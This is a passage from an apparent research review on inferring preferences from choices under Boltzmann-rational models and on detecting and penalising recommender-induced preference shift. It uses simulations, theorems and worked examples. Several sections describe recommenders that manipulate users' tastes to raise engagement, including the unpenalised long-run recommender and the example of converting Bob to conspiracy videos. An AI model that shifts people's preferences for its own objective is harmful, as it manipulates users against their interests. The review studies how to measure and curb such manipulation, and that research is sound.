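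Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. In the approach Armstrong and Mindermann describe, a neural network starts out as a noisily rational planner and then adapts to a biased person's behaviour. This works only if the person is fairly close to noisily rational, or if the network has examples from which it can learn how the person plans. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. They concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the advantage over assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited. Shah's team attributed this to the neural network, which was less reliable than exact planning.

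### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how much it matters if the Boltzmann assumption is only roughly right when the analyst has unlimited data. They use two tests of the inferred reward function. It passes the easier test if it implies the same best behaviour as the true reward function. To pass the harder test, it must also rank every other way of behaving in the same order.

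The comparison covers a model in which the user always acts optimally, a Boltzmann model based on ordinary Q values, and the maximum causal entropy model.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best behaviour correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any error, if the real user gives every option some chance and picks the best ones most often | A wrong β |
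| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong β, and some others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong β |

Suppose a user values news at 1, sport at 0.6 and weather at 0, and clicks them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. No β produces these percentages from these values. An analyst who applies the Boltzmann formula anyway, with β at 1, infers values of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. These values rank the three topics correctly but can misrank feeds that mix them. An all-sport feed is worth 0.6 to this user and an even mix of news and weather is worth 0.5, but the inferred values put the mix ahead, at 0.97 against 0.69.

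If the analyst uses the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how choices lead to new situations, none of the three models guarantees that even the best behaviour will be inferred correctly. Skalse and Abate expected that a small error of this kind would usually lead to similar behaviour, but they counted any difference as a failure in their tests.

Skalse and Abate measure the size of the failure in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). To compare two reward functions, they remove everything from each that can't affect its ranking of behaviour, such as shaping terms, and rescale what is left to length 1. Their measure is half the straight-line distance between the two results, which is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are opposite.

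By this measure, no continuous model, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, can guarantee a distance below 1 when the user's behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts. The problem is easiest to see with a user who is nearly indifferent between news and sport. If someone clicks news 50.1% of the time on balanced slates, the Boltzmann formula with β = 2 gives news a value 0.002 higher than sport. At 49.9%, it gives sport the higher value by the same amount, so a very small change in behaviour reverses the inferred ranking.

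An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can also produce a distance of at least 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees between the two rescaled reward functions. In the series example, the viewer valued the two episodes at −1 and 3 and had a γ of 0.9. Suppose the analyst sets γ to 0.89. Rewards of 266.03 for episode 1, −297 for episode 2 and −300 for leaving after episode 1 then fit the viewer's choices perfectly, because the large numbers cancel. They no longer cancel at the viewer's actual γ of 0.9, where the inferred rewards make the whole series worth −1.27. A system acting on those rewards would advise the viewer not to start, even though the series is worth 1.70 to this viewer.

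An analyst who knew that leaving is always worth 0 would never choose those numbers. The same error in γ would then move the estimate for episode 1 only from −1 to −0.97. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance may avoid their negative results, but the analyst must be sure they haven't ruled out the true one.

### When better models give better answers

Hong and colleagues asked whether improving the choice model reliably improves the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted choice probabilities are exactly right and grows as they get worse. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

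Even an almost perfect choice model can lead to badly wrong inferences about preferences. Suppose a viewer can stop a video at any moment and usually prefers to stop early, but strongly likes stopping at one instant near the end. The instant is so short that the viewer hardly ever stops there, so a model that leaves out this quirk is almost perfect. But if the log contains a single stop, at exactly that instant, an analyst using the model will conclude that the viewer likes watching to the end. Hong and colleagues prove that a quirk like this can be constructed for any dataset when the options form a continuum. The resulting error in the inferred preferences can exceed half the largest possible squared distance, however accurate the model is.

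They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the recorded choices exactly. Their second result excludes such cases by assuming that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of each choice probability, drawn as a curve against the parameters, bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then, on average over datasets,

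squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · model error,

where the model error is the average divergence over the situations the user actually meets.

For example, suppose a user values news 0.5 points above sport and has a β of 1.5, but the analyst assumes β is 2. The user clicks news 67.9% of the time, so the analyst infers a difference of 0.375, which gives a squared error of 0.016. If the analyst knows the difference lies between −1 and 1, then c is 0.34, the divergence is 0.0066, and the formula's upper bound on the squared error is 0.039.

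Log-concavity roughly means that as an option becomes more rewarding, the user never becomes more likely to choose it, then less likely, then more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found an ordinary navigation task that breaks this rule. In a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

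Similar limits hold for people who are short-sighted or have false beliefs about how the world works, but these limits can be very loose. For example, with five options, rewards of up to 4, and a person whose discount factor is 0.97 when the model assumes 0.98, the formula allows a divergence of about 667, which rules out practically nothing.

The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated biased agents in three small grids and a moon-landing game, and used a model fitted to human play. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model got closer to the real behaviour, and small model errors never led to very bad estimates. But each experiment inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate exploit could hardly arise.

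The two sets of theorems are compatible because they measure different things under different assumptions. For the user who hardly cares, mistaking +0.002 for −0.002 is a negligible error by Hong and colleagues' measure (a squared error of 0.000016) but the worst possible error by Skalse and Abate's. The series example needs reward functions that differ by shaping. Log-concavity excludes these because the likelihood is flat between reward functions that predict the same choices. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether log-concavity holds in typical cases. The right measure also depends on the operator's purpose. A reversed preference of 0.002 does little harm to a user who sees one more slate, but it could matter if a recommender optimizes hard for it over years.

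### Biased users who are easier to read

Chan and colleagues tested how much ordinary biases matter, which worst-case theorems don't show. They used simulated people whose true rewards they knew, and created eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some planners were short-sighted, for instance, while others were too optimistic or overestimated their control over events.

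The main test used 20 random environments with ten situations each. Each simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions, and the researchers calculated the exact probability Bayes' rule gave the true one after 3, 15 or 30 steps. With 30 steps and the correct model of the bias, every kind of imperfect planner except the one based on prospect theory, which weighted losses and gains differently, could reveal more about its reward function than a perfectly rational planner if the bias had the right strength.

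In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they liked speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Those who planned three or five steps ahead tried to overtake by going off the road if they liked speed enough. The average loss when inferring a driver's reward function (minus the log of the probability given to the true one) was 1.383 for a horizon of seven steps, 0.824 for five and 0.690 for three. Guessing among the four possible reward functions would give 1.386.

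This advantage disappears if the analyst doesn't know about the bias. In the random environments, treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The harm from the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the biases.

The series example has both effects. A completely short-sighted viewer starts the series 26.9% of the time. An analyst who knows the viewer is short-sighted can calculate the first episode's value, −1, from the odds without working out the value of what comes later. An analyst who assumes that γ is 0.9 infers −3.74, because the viewer seems to give up a good second episode to avoid the first.

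Chan and colleagues found that an analyst who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring both. But the researchers had built in these biases one at a time. Real users would probably have several at once, and the analyst would have to find out which.

### Fitting β

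A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann rule but estimate β instead of guessing it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this separately for three kinds of feedback, in which people demonstrate a task, compare two attempts, or choose when to stop a robot. To fit β, the researchers gave people a goal and measured how consistently they pursued it. They then used the fitted value to infer unknown rewards.

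In simulated grids, the fitted β gave much better results than a default of 1 when people's behaviour was very noisy, and nearly matched the true β. This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong β leaves the ranking intact, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. With few choices, β determines how quickly the analyst becomes confident.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a sport lover with a β of 0.5 sees five balanced slates. There is a 6.3% chance that they click news exactly four times. If they do, an analyst who starts out 50% sure that this person is a news lover and uses the correct β will become 82% sure. An analyst who starts at the same 50% but uses a β of 2 will become 99.8% sure. More clicks would eventually correct both analysts, but the second would need much more evidence.

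Fitting β also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, though knowing their real bias often worked much better. It didn't help with optimists. When the optimism was strong, the Boltzmann rule fitted the behaviour badly under every reward function the researchers sampled, so no β could fix the poor fit.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that β affects which questions are worth asking. Demonstrations reveal more than comparisons when a person is fairly consistent, but less when the person is not. A demonstration is a choice among many possibilities, so a noisy person often gives one that reveals little about what they want. In a study of seven people, where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. It helped most when the system could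 choose which kind of feedback to request. A feed operator would find this hard to copy, because users don't browse towards a goal that the operator has set.

### A different β for every choice

Later work let β vary with the person's expertise or the difficulty of the question. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) go further and set β separately for every comparison. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

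A second language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the answer a person picked. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. If t is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and a choice with an 80% probability gets 0.05. Because D depends on the answer picked, someone who sees through a trick question still counts almost fully.

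Horter and colleagues tested this on a large set of questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The original language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a β of 1 for every comparison reduced this to 1.8%, while the variable β raised it to 67.6%. Other fixed values did about as badly as 1, because changing a fixed positive β in the Boltzmann formula rescales the learned values but keeps their order, so the answer that most labels favour still gets the higher value. With the variable β, three biased labels with a β of 0.05 count for less than one sound label with a β of 0.95.

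The method depends heavily on how well the judge recognises the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. Each comparison offered one correct answer and one biased one, so a judge that could recognise the bias could nearly pick the correct answer itself. The improvement may therefore come largely from the judge's ability to identify the correct answers. A feed has no correct answer, so a judge that reduced β for gossip clicks would be treating gossip as something the user doesn't really want, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

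### When β drifts, preferences seem to change

A constant error in β does limited harm when preferences are fixed. Changes in β over time are more dangerous. The tired news lovers who seemed to be switching to sport were an extreme case, with β at 0. The following calculation uses the Boltzmann formula to derive the effect of a smaller drop in β, but it doesn't measure how much β varies among real users.

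If the analyst assumes a fixed β, then with enough clicks

inferred difference = (actual β / assumed β) · true difference.

Suppose a user always values news 1 point above sport. Early in the evening, β is 2 and the user clicks news 88.1% of the time on balanced slates. By midnight, β has fallen to 0.5 and the user clicks news 62.2% of the time. An analyst who keeps β at 2 wrongly infers that the user's preference for news over sport has fallen from 1 point to 0.25.

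This could also distort comparisons between recommenders. Suppose one recommender holds users' attention for ten clicks, all with β at 2, and another holds it for twenty, with β at 2 for the first ten and 0.5 for the rest. Users' preferences are the same under both and don't change. An analyst who pools each recommender's clicks and assumes β is always 2 infers an average difference of 1 under the first and 0.55 under the second, and may conclude that the second recommender weakened users' taste for news.

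If β rises, preferences seem to become more extreme even if they haven't changed. A new user may click erratically at first, then more consistently after learning what the headlines mean, so that β rises from 1 to 2. An analyst who assumes that β is 1 throughout would infer that the user's preference for news had doubled, and might blame the recommender for polarising the user. The method of Carroll and colleagues could produce these errors when it uses a fixed β, although they also tested a misspecified choice model in simulation.

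As with fixed preferences, the analyst can't distinguish a change in β from a proportional change in every preference, even with more clicks. Other preference changes are easier to recognise because a change in β can't produce the same effect. As long as β stays positive, changing it can't make a user who preferred news start to prefer sport, or shrink the difference between news and sport while leaving the difference between sport and weather the same. To detect a general loss of consistency, the operator could occasionally include a choice between options whose values are unlikely to have changed, such as a sharp and a blurred copy of the same video. If users become less likely to choose the sharp copy late at night, β has probably fallen, and the analyst can use the size of the drop to correct the other estimates. This assumes that tiredness affects these test choices and ordinary choices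 equally, and that users still care as much about picture quality.

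## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

A platform can check its predictions of clicks against the clicks users later make, but it has no record of their preferences to check inferences against. A researcher can instead simulate users whose preferences are known. The program makes choices based on those preferences, the inference method receives only the slates and clicks, and the researcher compares the inferred preferences with the true ones. Simulated users can also respond to a recommender that has never been run, so the researcher isn't limited to the responses in a stored log. Carroll and colleagues tested their method this way.

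### Users on a circle

In the simulation, each item and each user's taste is a direction on a circle, with directions spaced 10 degrees apart. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, so an item that matches the user's taste exactly is worth 1, one 60 degrees away is worth 0.5 and one on the opposite side is worth −1. The catalogue covers the circle evenly. Users click according to the Boltzmann rule, with each kind of item weighted by its share of the slate.

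After each slate, users choose their next preference. Carroll and colleagues adapted this step from a 2021 theory by the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people adopt preferences that are convenient to have. A simulated user first guesses what future slates will contain by cubing the shares in the current slate and rescaling them, so someone who sees 80% news expects 98.5% news. The user then scores every preference they could adopt, giving 90% weight to how much they would value their next click by their present preference and 10% to how much they would value it by the new one. They pick among the candidates using the Boltzmann rule, so their preferences tend to drift towards whatever they expect to see.

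The rationality coefficient β depends on the user's taste, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. Users start at around 130 degrees. On an evenly mixed slate, the Boltzmann formula gives an average value per click of 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and 0.86 for a user at 270 degrees, because the second user clicks more consistently on what they like. A recommender that maximises the value of clicks therefore gains by moving users to 270 degrees, although that taste is no better for them than any other.

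### How well the method recovered preferences

Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, trained their network on 7,500 and tested it on the other 2,500. They compared it with exact inference using the true drift rule, which gives the best achievable estimates. The network estimated users' initial and next preferences nearly as well as exact inference did. It was somewhat less accurate at estimating what a user's preferences would have been under a different recommender.

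They also gave the network a wrong curve for how β varies with taste. The estimates stayed close to exact inference, though they got worse as the error in β grew. The network's predictions of held-out clicks also got worse, so an operator could use those predictions to choose between candidate choice models. This check is easier here than it would be with real users, because every simulated taste has the same strength and a wrong β can't be offset by a stronger or weaker preference. β also changes only when the taste does, so the simulation has no equivalent of the user who clicks more carelessly late at night.

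Carroll and colleagues also tested predictions of how a whole population's preferences would develop under a random recommender, which in this simulation always shows an evenly mixed slate. The training data contained no such recommender, yet the predicted drift of 1,000 simulated users resembled the true drift. This was a fairly easy case because, in half of the training histories, each slate had an 80% chance of being the even one. The chance of ten even slates in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so roughly 400 of the 7,500 training histories must have looked exactly like the random recommender's. Carroll and colleagues intended this similarity because they expect a real operator to pick a baseline close to a recommender it has already run.

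### Two baselines and a penalty

An operator who can estimate how far a recommender shifts people's preferences still has to decide how much shift to accept. Carroll and colleagues name some shifts that they trust not to be too harmful and treat large departures from those as a warning, so they don't have to define bad shifts.

Their simpler baseline is the user's initial preferences. They call it very crude, because people change their minds for good reasons, and a system that only minimised the distance from this baseline would be optimised to prevent any change. The other baseline is how preferences would drift under random slates, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would use the preferences someone would develop if they could see all the content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, but random slates at least remove the recommender's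 influence over what the user sees.

To measure the distance from a baseline, they take the items the user clicked and value them twice, once by the user's current preferences and once by the baseline preferences. The difference is the penalty. If V is the value by current preferences, A the value by initial preferences and B the value by random-slate preferences, the penalised objective is

V − ν₁·(V − A) − ν₂·(V − B),

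where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. With both at one third, this is a third of V + A + B, the equally weighted sum that Carroll and colleagues used.

Suppose a recommender has turned a sport lover into a news lover, and random slates would have left them a sport lover. A news click is now worth 1 by the user's current preferences and 0 by both baselines (their initial preferences and their preferences under random slates), for a total of 1. A sport click is worth 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The penalised objective therefore favours showing this user sport, and gives the recommender little incentive to convert them in the first place.

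### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues trained two "myopic" recommenders to maximise the score of the next click only, and two others to maximise the score over the long run. Each recommender chose from six slates, each concentrated around a different direction. The following totals are averages over 1,000 simulated users, for recommenders trained directly on the true users. Small differences in the sums come from rounding.

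| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-slate preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement, which is value measured by users' current preferences. It achieved this by shifting users' preferences away from their initial ones and toward one part of the circle. Measured by users' initial preferences, the items they clicked had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same way, but less.

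With the penalty, the long-run recommender kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below even the unpenalised myopic system. A company that earns money from engagement might not consider that slight. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised recommender was trained on that sum, so the rise shows only that it could learn the objective. To argue that the objective is a good one, Carroll and colleagues rely on how the plotted drift looks.

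### When the operator has only the learned model

Those recommenders were trained on the true users, which would be risky with real people. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained recommenders on users simulated by the learned network, and used the same network to estimate the scores.

| Long-run recommender | True sum | Sum according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
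| Penalised, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalised recommender trained on the learned model did nearly as well as the one trained on true users. The model also correctly rated both penalised systems far above both unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues say that the relative ordering of the systems stayed the same. This is true when comparing penalised systems with unpenalised ones, but the model reverses the order of the two penalised systems.

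The sizes of the scores are less reliable. The model overestimates the scores of both unpenalised recommenders and slightly underestimates those of both penalised ones. Its largest overestimate is for the worst system, which it scores at 7.17 when the true sum is 3.36. An operator could use the model to choose the better system correctly, but would approve two recommenders with true sums of only 6.33 and 3.36 if the rule were to launch anything with an estimated sum above 7.

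Most of this error comes from the random-slate baseline. For the worst system, the model's estimate of engagement is almost exact, at 6.49 against a true value of 6.40. But it estimates that if these users had seen random slates instead, they would have mildly liked the items they clicked (1.48), when in fact they would have disliked them (−1.83). This estimate requires predicting what the same user's preferences would have been under another recommender, the task on which the network did worst. The training histories may also have contained few cases of a recommender pushing someone steadily in one direction, as the unpenalised systems learned to do.

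The experiment shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The simulated users followed the Boltzmann rule, and the wrong model that Carroll and colleagues tried was wrong only in its value of β. The simulation used a single drift rule, and users' beliefs about future slates were the only beliefs that affected it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users' preferences depend on many other beliefs, which might take much more data to capture. They also say they chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the experiment can't show how often real recommenders do so. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that simulations of recommenders often leave out periodic retraining. Carroll and colleagues left it out too, since the recommenders they scored stayed fixed after training.

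### Other ways for tastes to drift

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that researchers either take a drift rule from existing theory or learn one from data. Carroll and colleagues' method learns the rule, but testing it still required a ready-made rule to generate the simulated users. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) criticises that ready-made rule. Carroll and colleagues' paper doesn't discuss whether people who use recommenders adopt convenient preferences, or how the rule relates to better-documented psychological effects.

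Curmei and colleagues turn three such effects into formulas. Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often, and each item v moves the preferences p a fixed fraction γ of the way towards it:

p_new = p + γ·(v − p).

Suppose γ is 0.1 and a user values sport at 0.8 and news at 0.2. After twenty news stories, the user values news at 0.90 and sport at 0.10. The user's preferences shift toward news even though they liked it less to begin with, whereas in Dean and Morgenstern's model an item the user dislikes pushes their preferences further away from it.

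Under operant conditioning, the user's preferences shift towards items that turn out better than expected and away from those that turn out worse. Under hedonic adaptation, preferences return to a fixed personal baseline whatever the recommender shows.

Curmei and colleagues ran each rule with several recommenders, and the resulting histories differed sharply. With mere exposure, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating drew users towards a single item and kept them there. With operant conditioning, the same recommender produced cycles in which the user's interest grew until their expectations caught up, a mild disappointment put them off, and they lost interest in everything before a new enthusiasm began. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, and say the prediction may reveal a weakness in their formula. They hadn't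 tested any of the three rules on data from a deployed recommender.

The drift rule also determines what the random-slate baseline means. In Curmei and colleagues' simulation of mere exposure, random items pull the user in all directions, so the user's preferences end up fluctuating around zero. A penalty based on this baseline would compare every user with someone who has no strong tastes, and so give the recommender little guidance. With hedonic adaptation alone, every recommender leads to the same preferences. The random-slate comparison would then correctly show no influence, while the comparison with initial preferences would attribute to the recommender a change that would have happened anyway.

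Drifting tastes can make other common measures misleading too. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's preferences are already moving. For users with fixed tastes, it did worse than a standard softmax recommender. For users subject to the mere-exposure effect, it produced higher engagement and more varied recommendations than the softmax recommender, because it kept shifting their tastes. An operator who tracked only engagement and diversity would see these gains but not the shifts in taste that produced them.

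Restraint doesn't always reduce engagement in simulation. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use*, combined a module that maximises engagement with one that discourages excessive sessions. They ran the system 200 times for each type of simulated user, with types differing in impulsivity and preferences. Addiction-like behaviour fell without a drop in engagement. Their users and aims differ from those of Carroll and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict, but an operator can't assume that protecting preferences always leads to the 30% loss.

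*Algorithmic Drift* (2024) instead measures drift in behaviour. It sorts simulated users into non-radicalised, semi-radicalised and radicalised by the proportion of items they interacted with that were harmful. This avoids inferring preferences, but someone has to decide which items are harmful.

### One choice rule for everyone

Carroll and colleagues' simulated users all follow the same choice rule. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested how well a single rule fits a varied population, using film ratings from 2,461 real people. In each of 24 simulated months, a recommender offered every simulated user ten films, the user picked some of them according to a choice rule, and the recommender retrained on the results. Ungruh and colleagues repeated this with five recommenders and 14 choice rules, then compared the mix of genres in each simulated user's list with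 the mix in the real person's.

One rule had the best or joint-best average for every recommender, but it was the best fit for at most 25.8% of users. Under this rule, the chance of picking a film falls exponentially with its place in the list, much like a Boltzmann rule that uses position instead of value. Four of the other rules differ only in how quickly the chance falls. For the recommender with the 25.8% figure, these five rules together were the best fit for 54% of users. Much of the variation between people may therefore be in something like β, which is easier to allow for than a different form of rule for each user.

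Ungruh and colleagues then gave each user the rule that had fitted them best under one recommender and tested this mixture with the other four. The mixture did better than any one rule applied to all users in three of the four cases. The largest gain was from 0.873 to 0.878, on a scale with a maximum of 1. They had also chosen each user's rule with the same later ratings they used to score it. The genre measure favors rules that add few films to the list, even if they pick them badly, because both lists include a year of real ratings from before the simulation began.

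A simulation in which everyone chooses by the same rule can't show how well an inference method works on a mixed population, where some people read the whole slate and others click whatever is at the top. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) compared children's simulated and real listening over time, and questioned whether behavioural assumptions are a reliable way to model users.

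### Users played by language models

Some recent simulations replace the formulas with a language model that plays the user. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), the model writes a psychological profile of a real person from their past interactions. This profile stays fixed, while a second one changes as the simulated user picks items.

*SimUSER* (2025) tested whether such users come to like what they see. A recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and they rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Their ratings of action and horror films tended to rise, particularly after 20 pages, and their ratings of very different genres were generally lower. This resembles the mere-exposure effect, but the language model may have produced it because its training data described people who behave that way. The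 result doesn't measure how large the effect is in a human audience.

Simulated users of this kind also weaken the main advantage of simulation, that the researcher knows the true preferences. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examined simulators whose instructions specify what a user likes and, separately, how active they are. The activity setting should affect only how long the user browses, but it also changed which items the user engaged with, and this distorted the satisfaction scores. The choices therefore reflected preferences that differed from those in the instructions and were not recorded anywhere.

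### Which preferences should count?

Even a perfect simulation would not settle which baseline to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, written by three of the four people who ran the 2022 experiment, takes up this problem. It assumes that the system knows exactly what a person would want in every state and how its actions would change those wants, then compares eight objectives the system could pursue. Each either allows influence that seems wrong or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

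In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first video is worth −100 to him but converts him, and each later one is worth 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at the time, will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The unpenalised long-run recommender in the 2022 experiment optimised this kind of objective.

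Judging everything by initial preferences would protect Bob, but it fails in other cases. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system started, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to lose interest. The paper also describes Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, and he will lose 10 points of satisfaction per step. Using the preferences he would have had without the system doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

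A stricter option is to forbid any influence, so that preferences develop as they would have without the system. In most of the paper's examples, the system can comply only by doing nothing. The paper also proposes allowing influence only if the outcome is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would permit a change that every version of the person welcomes, but in Bob's case the system could still only do nothing.

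Choosing the right objective takes more than mathematics, because the same numbers can apply to different situations. If the videos were piano lessons that Bob resented at first and later loved, many people would want the system to persist.

The 2022 objective adds together three of these ways of judging, which Carroll and colleagues describe as hedging their bets, but it still involves a value judgement. Under the penalised long-run recommender, the items users clicked were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences and only 5.28 by their current ones, so the system served their initial preferences better. That is welcome if the users had been manipulated in the meantime, but paternalistic if their preferences had simply changed. Random slates aren't neutral either, since in the simulation they moved users' preferences from around 130 degrees towards the peak at 80.

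Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the baseline an explicit choice that depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be the influence of a human tutor. They reject a baseline of no intervention for someone whose preferences are already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They propose limits on how far a system may move someone's preferences from the baseline, both in total and at any one step. They offer a framework but report no experiment. Their measure can miss influence because it compares average preferences. It would register none if a recommender turned an indifferent user into either a committed news lover or a committed sport lover with equal probability.

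The reason for a change in preferences matters as well as its size. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes between changes in people's moral preferences that an AI system should follow and changes it might ignore. A system could give later decisions more weight if they reflect more careful thought, but it should use a method that is robust to noise if the differences are random.

An operator could also ask users whether they approve of how they have changed. Kanwal and Tran include such a condition, which judges everything that happened by the person's final preferences. On its own, this condition would allow a system to manipulate users. By Bob's final preferences, even the video that converted him was a good recommendation, so the condition would favor showing it even if the system planned only one step ahead. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine the condition with their limits on influence,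 which again require someone to choose a baseline.

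## Experiments with people and animals

Experimenters can sometimes control what people or animals want. Players of a game usually try to raise the score, and a mouse that has gone without water wants to drink. Researchers who know the goal can test how well a choice model predicts behaviour, or use the behaviour to infer something else, such as what a player believes.

### Players who misjudge the game

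In the two-episode series, 85.1% of viewers start if they are sure that a second episode exists. If only 59.2% start, an analyst who knows β, γ and the viewers' rewards can infer that viewers think there is a 50% chance that it exists.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers knew the goal, but not how the players expected the craft to respond to the controls. They assumed that players follow the soft Bellman equations using the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) they expect, instead of the game's true ones. They then found the expected probabilities that make the recorded moves most likely.

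A single goal isn't enough to infer what players believe about the controls, because if everyone is always trying to reach the same spot, a belief that every button leads there would explain any way of playing. The researchers therefore used nine landing sites. They also limited the candidate beliefs to mixtures of 100 random settings of the game's physics, such as its speed and engine power.

Twelve people each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. Their unassisted play was most consistent with expecting the game to run more slowly than it did. The assistance inferred where a player expected each button press to move the craft, then chose the control that would come closest to that result in the real game. Players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their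 intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that the assistance works but weaker evidence about what the players believed. The assisted craft flew 30% slower on average, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. Reddy and colleagues didn't compare their method with simply slowing the craft down. They also suggest that people may know the physics but plan with a simplified version of it because the full calculation is too hard. Asking players to predict where the craft would drift after a button press would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

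Each player received assistance based on recordings of earlier players, and a model fitted later to the player's own recordings gave the same result. The study therefore found an error the players shared, but it doesn't show whether the method can detect differences between people. Reddy and colleagues used inferred beliefs to recover unknown rewards only in experiments with simulated users.

Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) inferred preferences together with false beliefs and inconsistent discounting. A person who discounts inconsistently may plan at noon to go to bed early, then stay up reading gossip because the immediate pleasure counts for more at midnight. With a model that allows for this, one can infer that the reader values sleep more than gossip. Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the choices they had given the model, and people too explained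 some of them as systematic lapses. This agreement suggests that the model includes some of the assumptions people use to judge each other. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any such inference needs assumptions of this kind. The agreement doesn't show that either the people's or the model's inferences were correct.

### Cooks who repeat their mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested how well the Boltzmann rule predicts people's actions when the reward is known. They used recordings, each about three minutes long, of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. They used the game's scoring to calculate what a Boltzmann-rational cook would do at each moment, then compared this with what the players did. In all three kitchen layouts, the rule predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing.

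Part of this failure comes from "stay" actions, in which players did nothing and which made up most of the data. The Boltzmann rule predicted the remaining actions better than the full record, though still less well than the alternatives did. Laidlaw and Dragan also set β at 10 instead of fitting it to the players, after finding that simulated cooks with a lower β scored almost nothing.

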